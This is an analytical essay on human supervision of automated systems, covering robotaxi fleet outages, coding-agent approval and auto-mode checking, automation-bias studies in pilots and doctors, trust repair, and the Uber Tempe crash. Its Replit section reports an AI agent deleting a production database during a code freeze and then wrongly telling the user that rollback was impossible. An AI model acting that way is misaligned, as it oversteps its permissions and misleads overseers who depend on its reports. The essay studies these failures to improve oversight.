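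The nuclear industry has tried to make procedures more general. Shorrock and Straeter distinguish event-based procedures, written for a known failure such as the loss of one kind of radar, from symptom-based ones, which start from what the operator can see. An operator can use a symptom-based procedure without first identifying the fault, which avoids the danger of confidently following a procedure written for a different event.

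General strategies take time to apply, so they can't replace memorised responses in every emergency. De Crespigny's aircraft was flying steadily, so he had time to ask which systems still worked. The driver at Talerddig needed an action that came to mind within seconds, and the crew of Air France Flight 447 needed to set a known nose angle and engine power as soon as they lost their airspeed readings. Training for such cases should teach a few memorised actions that are safe under several possible explanations of the problem and give people time to think.

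*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea of irony, in which a solution makes the problem worse, to the human factors field's reliance on training, procedures and design. The sander test at Talerddig is a good example of how a procedure can do this. Staff carried it out often, and each success gave them more confidence in a circuit they had not tested.

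### Why rare failures need more training

Bainbridge claims that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. If the automation fails every 100 hours, an operator who works 1,600 hours a year takes over 16 times a year and gets plenty of practice. If it fails every 16,000 hours, the same operator takes over once in ten years. Two simulator sessions a year would then provide 20 rehearsals for every real failure, and the employer would have to pay for all of them.

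The second operator will use the training 160 times less often, so it is worth less if a failure would only mean losing some money or time. An employer could then reasonably accept a clumsy recovery, or let the system shut itself down. Infrequent use is a much weaker reason to value the training less if a single failed recovery can kill people and the system can't simply stop. For those systems, the automation budget should include the cost of practice from the start, along with the staff hours needed to release people for it.

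## Supervising many vehicles or software agents at once

An employer can spread the cost of a trained supervisor by putting one person in charge of several systems. Driverless taxis, for example, would save little on wages if each car needed its own remote attendant. Some programmers now run several AI agents at once. The number of systems one person can handle depends on how long each can be left alone and how long it takes to help it.

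### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, which is how long it can work before it needs attention. The *interaction time* is how long the person then takes to get it working again. The usual formula is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

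Suppose a driverless car runs for ten minutes between problems, and a remote operator needs one minute to resolve each one. While the first car runs by itself, the operator can help ten others, so the fan-out is 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11.

This works only if the cars need help one after another. If all eleven stop together, the last car waits ten minutes for the operator, and the average wait is five minutes. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it uses only average times. Crandall and Cummings (2007), who studied teams of one person and several robots, explicitly assumed that the robots perform independent tasks. Taxis in one fleet share their software, their data network and often the same streets, so a single cause can stop many of them.

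Even independent cars sometimes need help at the same moment. If the running and helping times vary randomly around the same averages (exponentially, in the standard queueing model), a car in a fleet of eleven waits a little over two minutes on average, although the operator is idle about a sixth of the time. With six cars, the average wait falls to about 40 seconds, but the company has to pay for an operator who is idle nearly half the time.

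Switching between cases also takes time, because the operator has to find out where the new car is, what is around it and why it stopped. If that takes 30 seconds on top of the minute of help, the fan-out drops from 11 to 7.7, and the last of eleven stopped cars waits 15 minutes. This effort is hard to time directly because people may still be thinking about one robot while looking at another. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measured the fan-out and how long robots stayed active, and calculated the interaction effort from those. Operators also tend to check on a robot sooner than they need to, since they can't know exactly when it will get into trouble, so the formula often overestimates how many robots they can manage.

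### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has remote staff who give advice when a car requests it, while the car continues to do the driving. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per staff member, or fewer if some of the cars were parked.

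An agent who spends 30 seconds on each request can handle 43 cars only if each car runs for 21 minutes between requests. If something cuts that interval to five minutes for every car, the same agent can handle only 11.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car may first send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to cross, and it waits until somebody answers. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, and the city's emergency services gave their account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table combines the two accounts.

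| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights went dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reached the substation fire that caused the power cut and had to move a Waymo car out of the way |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rose well above normal, and answers slowed |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance set out, and a stopped Waymo car on its route delayed it by 40 minutes |
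| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports to the city about driverless cars reached their peak |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently because it counted each stop as a separate car. Waymo says that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion, and that in over 96 per cent of them the car eventually drove on by itself. That figure would include a car that blocked a junction for half an hour before driving off. The filing doesn't give the number of requests or the waiting times, so outsiders can't work out how many more agents would have prevented the backlog.

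Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post of 23 December, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the power cut. The cars could evidently handle most junctions alone. Problems arose in the minority of cases where they requested confirmation, because many requests arrived together and each car waiting for an answer held up the traffic behind it. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so staff might have to free particular cars first. A staff member who answers requests in the order they arrive may spend a minute on a car that still can't move afterwards.

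City staff could have told Waymo which cars mattered most, but they also had to wait. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls totaled more than two and a half hours, mostly on hold, and one person was on the line for 53 minutes. City records show at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved driverless cars, while Waymo knew of two. The city admits that it can't separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut using its records, but the delayed ambulance is a specific and serious case.

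The emergency was apparent only from the total number of confirmation requests, because each one was routine. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which suggests that it had none before. Staff can now also mark a whole region as having a blackout. This deals with the shared cause once for the whole area, so cars there send fewer requests. However, a wrong marking could make every car there less cautious about a light it had failed to detect. Waymo also told a city hearing in March that it had improved training for hotline staff and introduced a system for prioritising problems.

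These changes mostly address power cuts. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there again on 18 November 2026, after cars stopped on flooded streets and blocked junctions. An alert for an unusual number of requests of any kind would be more useful than one for traffic lights alone.

### Wuhan, where remote help failed

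On the evening of 31 March 2026, around 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that nobody was injured, but some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that their safety strategy for this was to stop where they were. Several other vehicles hit the stationary taxis from behind.

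More remote staff would not have helped if the connection was down. Passenger support also failed. One passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system ended each call, and it took more than 20 phone calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

Stopping in place is a reasonable response when a single car on a quiet street can't determine how to proceed, but it is much more dangerous when a whole fleet does it on ring roads and elevated highways. A designer who tests one car at a time may never see that danger.

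Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day and resumed it in three districts in August. Chinese regulators also paused new autonomous driving permits, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). A draft national standard completed in June would require a car's onboard system to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance safely.

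### Two ways to supervise a software agent

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by editing files, running commands or sending messages. Programmers supervise coding agents in two main ways. They can approve each step, so that the agent waits for permission before running a command. Or they can let the agent run, watch some of what it does and interrupt if it goes wrong.

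A person who approves each action beforehand can stop a bad one, but has to monitor the agent constantly. Interrupting the agent while it is working may be too late, because a command can delete a database faster than anyone can read the command.

Careless approval raises fan-out, because the formula counts an interaction as complete when the machine starts working again, whether or not the person has checked anything. If an agent works for 30 seconds between permission requests and the programmer takes ten seconds to read each one, the programmer can keep four agents going. Someone who clicks "approve" within a second without reading could in theory keep 31 going.

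Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Newer users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

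Anthropic interprets the data as showing that experienced users stop approving each step but still monitor the agent and intervene when necessary. This is plausible, but the data also fit less favourable readings. A turn without approvals may contain many more steps, so interruptions per step may not have increased. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users and may have worked this way from the start. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), a category that covers more than catching mistakes.

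Agents can also contribute to oversight by pausing to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This relieves the person of some watching, but it depends on the agent recognising that it is unsure, which it won't do when it has confidently misunderstood an instruction.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. A programmer who comes back after 45 minutes has to work out what the agent did and why, much like the remote operator who turns to an unfamiliar car.

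### A dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people notice a bad step when an agent asks for approval. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

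Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The decline looks like fatigue or habit, though testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start. The cause of the decline can't be the main problem, because about five in six testers missed the command even early in a session.

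The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It used the study to support *auto mode*, in which a second AI model, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still, the testers would have had to be exceptionally careless to account for the whole gap between 14 and 89 per cent.

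In everyday use, people approve 97 per cent of permission requests in Claude Code. Nearly all of these requests may be safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But people can stop checking requests that are almost always harmless, just as they can stop responding to alarms that are almost always false. By contrast, users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Some of these rejections will be matters of taste, but people clearly read plans before answering. With a plan, users decide about the whole task, which they understand, while a permission request may show them one obscure command out of context.

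Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. If the mode's checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users therefore get fewer requests, but the requests come when the agent is already in difficulty, and users may have paid little attention until then.

### The Replit database deletion

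In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, an online platform for writing and running software. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, but the agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live data.

Most of what is known comes from posts by Lemkin and by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. Both agree that an agent that was supposed to be doing development work had permission to delete live data. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, and evidently no technical barrier enforced it. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it should never have been possible.

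Lemkin then had only the agent's account of the damage to help him decide what to do. The agent told him that it had destroyed all versions of the database and ruled out a rollback, which would have returned the database to an earlier state. In posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Lemkin wrote that this was wrong and that the rollback worked. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) also reports that he recovered the data. Automation bias might have led someone else to trust the agent and give up on data that was still there.

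The agent also gave a reason for the deletion, writing that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. This is poor evidence about the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible reason without any record of what caused its action. A log of the commands and the permissions in force would have been more useful to Lemkin, and so would a list of available backups compiled without the agent.

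Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system, and developing a planning-only mode that lets people discuss changes with the agent without giving it access to the live code. Separating the databases is the best of these measures because it works even if the agent ignores an instruction and the supervisor isn't watching.

### Comparing the remedies

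Asking for approval only before irreversible steps would remove most requests. Anthropic classified 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public API as irreversible. At that rate, an agent would ask eight times in 1,000 actions instead of before every one. The user would have more time for each request and better reason to take it seriously. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people then catch more errors, though the rejection rate for plans is encouraging.

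It is hard to decide which steps are irreversible. The same command can be trivial in a test folder and disastrous on a live server. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, and the Replit agent was wrong about whether its deletion could be undone. It is safer for operators to list the commands and databases that need approval than to let the agent decide.

*Undo* works even if nobody noticed the error beforehand. It doesn't help with a leaked password or an email already sent to a customer, and it becomes less useful the longer the error goes unnoticed. If a company restores last night's copy of a database, it loses today's orders unless it has stored them elsewhere. The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach, or one mistake could destroy both the database and the backup.

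With *staged permissions*, an agent's freedom depends on how much harm an action could do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three stages. The agent can read files freely, and it can edit files within the project because programmers can review and reverse those changes later. Commands that could do damage elsewhere go to the automatic checker, which Anthropic warns is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. For an agent like Replit's, the first restriction to add would be read-only access to live data. Permissions can't prevent every error, since an agent may do harm with access it legitimately needs, but they limit how much a tired or distracted supervisor has to catch.

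The ability to undo actions is of little use to a robotaxi company, because an ambulance that has lost 40 minutes can't recover them. *Staffing for peaks* matters more. In the example of eleven cars that stop together, four operators would reach the last car after two minutes instead of ten, but on an ordinary day three of them would have little to do. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

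A company can share reserve staff between cities, since two cities seldom lose power on the same evening, but this doesn't help if a software fault stops cars everywhere. The reserve also has to include people who can drive to a stopped car and move it. SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals during the San Francisco power cut that no remote agent could have done. San Francisco's agencies want emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and want companies to test them with the city. A company that can't pay for enough staff could run fewer cars in one area, or suspend the service when requests start to rise instead of an hour later.

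Software teams also have peaks in workload. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight that return finished code for review by morning, so a lot of work can be waiting when people arrive. Code can wait safely as long as nobody deploys it before the review, but a car stopped across a junction obstructs traffic for as long as it waits. Robotaxi designers could reduce the need for peak staffing by making cars pull out of traffic before they ask for help, wherever there is room.

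## Relying on the machine's advice and trusting it after an error

Jason Lemkin recovered his database with a rollback that the Replit agent had ruled out. Many supervisors likewise have to judge a machine's advice rather than its actions. A doctor reads a suggested diagnosis, or a pilot reads an engine fire warning, and the system takes no further action until the person decides what to do.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own checking. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice, either without looking at other available information or in spite of it (a *commission error*), or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an *omission error*). Omission errors overlap with complacency, since both involve too little checking.

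### The 1999 experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did the same simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press.

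There were 100 events in just over an hour. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction in another six. The researchers had told participants that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

Participants with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3 per cent. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Only one person followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

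They did this even though, on average, they thought the aid was right only about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Moray and Inagaki's argument about sensible sampling is a partial defence of the participants, because someone busy with a joystick may reasonably check a good aid less often. But participants with the aid did not track the target significantly better, so checking less seems to have helped their tracking little.

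Pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down anyway, although they later said in a questionnaire that the message alone did not justify doing so.

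Adding a second person may not help much. In another experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs, and the pairs did no better. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction also made no significant difference. Telling participants about automation bias beforehand reduced commission errors but not omission errors, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas nothing prompts them to look for an event the system hasn't announced.

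### Doctors with wrong advice from a language model

Doctors now get advice from language models on much harder questions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan ran with 44 doctors in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

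| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the reasoning score in those cases was about 28 points lower, a large effect for doctors recently trained in this problem. The trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but it can't show how much worse it is than no advice, because no group worked without the model. The comparison group had good advice on the three cases, and part of the gap may reflect how much that advice helped.

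In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) studied thirteen Spanish family doctors in 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the researchers hid them from the doctor in a random selection of consultations. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56 per cent of consultations if the suggestion was visible and in 39 per cent if it was hidden.

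Doctors therefore often make the same mistake as the machine even without seeing its advice, so simply counting agreements with wrong advice exaggerates automation bias. The remaining gap of 17 points was not statistically significant. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one more often with the assistant (75 per cent of consultations) than without it (62 per cent). Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, took part in the study.

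Experience gives some protection against a machine's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, all groups rated roughly 80 per cent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20 per cent correctly and very experienced ones only 46 per cent. The test was unusually hard, because the suggestions were wrong in 30 per cent of cases after a perfect start.

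Wrong advice also varies in how persuasive it is. In a study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease. They then saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks, judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

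In 48 cases, a doctor began with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the passages supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. A passage about the right disease or drug may make a wrong answer look well founded even if it contains nothing that settles the question.

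These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which passages looked convincing, so doctors already leaning towards the system's answer may have judged its sources more favourably. Still, citations are supposed to help doctors catch errors, and here they may have made errors harder to catch.

A warning tied to the individual case seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors who could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors saw the model's benchmark accuracy, and a rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

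The result may not carry over fully to natural errors. Other models can probably spot a mistake a researcher has planted more easily than one they would make themselves. If all three shared the error, the light would be green, much as the *Royal Majesty*'s two position estimates agreed because both came from dead reckoning.

### Calibrated trust

A doctor who rejected all of a system's advice would avoid commission errors but lose the system's benefits. The aim is to rely on the system when, and only when, it is right, which depends partly on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Calibrated trust* matches what the automation can do, overtrust exceeds it, and distrust falls short of it.

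Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from *reliance*, which is what people do. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, the students in the 1999 experiment underrated the aid but followed it anyway.

Trust can be right on average and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a diagnostic aid is right in 95 per cent of common cases and 60 per cent of rare ones, and six cases in seven are common. Its overall accuracy is 90 per cent. A doctor who expects 90 per cent every time is right on average, but will accept its advice on rare diseases far too readily. Lee and See use *resolution* for how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and *specificity* for how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the machine or to its current state.

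Chiou thinks this approach suits tasks in which a person accepts or rejects a machine's signals, but falls short for more autonomous systems in open settings. There, trust also depends on how the person's and the machine's decisions affect each other and on whether their values agree. Lemkin, for example, needed to know whether the agent would obey a code freeze, which he could not have learned from how often its code worked.

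### How trust changes after a fault

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray used a simulated pasteurisation plant to study operators' trust in automatic controllers. Operators could control parts of the plant by hand or leave them to the controllers, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. The researchers introduced both brief and lasting faults.

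Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments with this plant. A fault affected trust over several trials, so trust did not recover as soon as the plant worked properly again. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, add that Lee and Moray's mathematical model needed information only from the current trial and the one before. Earlier trials did not improve its fit.

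A model with such a short memory can still produce a slow recovery, because trust in the previous trial already reflects what happened before it. Suppose an operator's trust is normally 80 points out of 100, a fault cuts it to 40, and each trouble-free trial closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap. Trust then rises to 56, 66, 71, 75 and 77. After five good trials it is still three points short, although the operator has responded to only one trial at a time. (These figures are invented to show the mechanism and are not Lee and Moray's estimates.)

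Operators tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and to work by hand when their self-confidence was higher. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias explained between 61 and 87 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. These percentages therefore do not measure the influence of trust and self-confidence alone.

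Two operators who both switch to manual may therefore need different help, because one may distrust a controller that works well while the other overestimates manual skills that have faded. Increasing trust in the controller would do little to help the second operator. Lee also found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, so some distrust is useful while a fault remains.

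Another finding from this kind of plant has held up less well. In 1996, Bonnie Muir and Moray reported that trust rested first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that faith was not the best predictor of trust and that the pattern did not match. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists this as a failure to replicate in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*. The repeat experiment tested the order in which trust develops, not Lee's results on recovery and self-confidence.

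### Abandoning a useful machine

People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine that would help them. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to choose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had first seen how well the model performed were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the person. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion* and argued that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

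This does not mean people dislike algorithms in general. In experiments that Jennifer Logg and colleagues published in 2019, people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a person. The participants had mostly not seen the adviser make mistakes. A 2021 experiment by Benedikt Berger and colleagues helps reconcile the findings. People relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know. A difference appeared only after they became familiar with advisers that erred, and it disappeared when the adviser visibly improved with experience.

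Doctors reject a good deal of correct advice, though not always because they have seen the machine fail. In Chanda's study, doctors started with a wrong answer in 171 cases where the system was right, and they did not adopt its answer in 61 of them. They gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the system was wrong. Doctors lost more correct answers through underuse than overuse here, mainly because the system was usually right.

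*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found something similar among ear specialists. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted the AI's in 395 cases and were right in 96 per cent of them, but were right in 32 per cent of the 104 cases where they rejected it. Professors rejected the AI's diagnosis more often than residents did, but were still right less than half the time when they did so.

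In routine care, it is harder to establish why clinicians reject advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes an expert panel's review of 1,000 alerts in which a language model had flagged a likely error. The panel considered about 92 per cent of the model's outputs safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed only 19.5 per cent and partly followed another 57.3 per cent. These figures do not establish that clinicians were averse to the model's advice, because they may have lacked time or a recommended drug.

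### What dropping an aid can cost

The NASA report on the 1999 experiment has enough detail to estimate how much abandoning an aid hurts performance. The table gives the average number of errors per participant in the 100 events.

| Events | Errors with the aid | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct instruction from the aid | 4.97 | 16.15 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
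| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 3.92 | About 0 |
| All 100 | 11.33 | 16.32 |

Suppose an operator who performs like the average participant notices a wrong instruction at the 20th event and switches the aid off. In the remaining 80 events, the operator will make about 13 errors instead of 9. Switching it off may feel prudent because the operator saw the aid's mistake but could not see the errors it had been preventing.

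Switching the aid off would be right in some circumstances. The aid prevented about 11 errors and introduced about 6 new ones, so it would do more harm than good if each new error did more than 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary one. It would also do more harm than good if instructions were missing or wrong in more than about 20 of every 100 events, compared with 12 in the experiment, assuming that people kept responding in the same way.

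One mistake in 20 events is poor evidence that the aid has passed that point. The operator could keep using the aid but check the kind of instruction it got wrong, for example by looking at the gauge before each reset while still accepting prompts about the map. This requires the specific trust that Lee and See describe. Muir and Moray's original study suggests that such trust may not come naturally, since distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, though not to independent components.

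### Apologies, explanations and performance

Designers have tried to repair trust after an error with methods people use on each other, such as apologies and promises. In 2015, Paul Robinette and colleagues tested both with 319 participants in a virtual office evacuation, where a robot that had already made a mistake offered to guide them out. Either message could restore trust if the robot gave it when the participant next had to decide whether to follow, but neither worked right after the mistake.

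Trust is harder to repair after repeated errors. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert reported in 2023 on an experiment in which a robot co-worker made several mistakes and responded with an apology, an explanation, a promise or a denial. None of these responses fully restored participants' view of the robot as trustworthy. Denials were least effective, and the other three had similar effects.

Explaining why an automated aid makes errors can restore people's reliance on it without helping them judge when to rely on it. In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with an automated aid. After seeing the aid make errors, students distrusted even a reliable one. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, students trusted and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

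An explanation would be more useful if it helped people predict the next error. A user who is told that the aid can mistake shadows for people knows which photographs to check, provided shadows are the main cause. A general explanation that every system makes mistakes only makes the error seem more acceptable.

Good performance after an error is a better reason for trust, because it is evidence about the machine. It rebuilt trust slowly in the pasteurisation plant, and Berger's experiment suggests that visible improvement also helps. But a run of successes can mislead if it does not include the conditions that caused the failure. If a car has failed to brake for a stationary vehicle, a thousand miles of following moving traffic does not show that the fault is fixed. The maker would have to test the car with stationary vehicles again.

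People may also keep relying on a machine after an error without any attempt to repair their trust. In a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues, a robot led 26 people to a meeting room, and for half of them it performed poorly on the way. Smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. All 26 followed the robot, although it led them away from the exit they had come in by. Some may have guessed that the emergency was staged. Even so, trying to raise their trust would have been the wrong response to the robot's earlier failure.

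The figures from the 1999 experiment show how an apology that fully restores an operator's trust could increase errors. Suppose a software fault raises the number of missing or wrong instructions from 12 to 30 in 100, and an apology persuades the operator to go on using the aid as before. At the error rates in the table, the operator would make about 20 errors in 100 events, compared with 13 without the aid.

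Language models make this more likely, because they can produce a fluent apology after any error even if nobody has changed the system. A supervisor needs to know what failed, whether anyone has fixed it, and how the corrected system performed in tests on the same kind of case. If nobody has fixed the fault, the supervisor needs a warning about when to ignore the machine, even though the warning may lower trust further.

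## Investigating a breakdown and assigning responsibility

After a serious accident, investigators have to find out what failed and how to prevent a repeat. Their methods differ, but a careful reconstruction usually involves five steps:

1. Put the machine's logs, video, phone records and witness accounts on a common timeline.
2. Establish what the person in charge could see and hear at each moment.
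3. Ask what the design, the training and the organisation had led that person to expect.
4. Test whether a timely response could have changed the outcome.
5. Write findings that follow from the evidence, and address recommendations to whoever can act on them.

Small errors in the timeline can change what appears to have happened. If a camera's clock and a car's clock differ by two seconds, a driver who looked up one second before a crash may seem to have watched the hazard for three seconds without reacting.

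### The Tempe timeline

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

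The investigators combined the software's log with video from a camera facing the operator. They checked the log's record of the car's movements against Volvo's recorders because Uber had supplied the log.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | Where the operator was looking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Began looking down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Down |
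| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, soon predicted to continue along the next lane | Down |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and planned to steer around her | Down |
| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second delay before braking | Down, then up at about 1 second |
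| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | At the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off when the operator turned the wheel | At the road |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The software had tracked her for more than five seconds, but each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. Without a record of her movement, it often treated her as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

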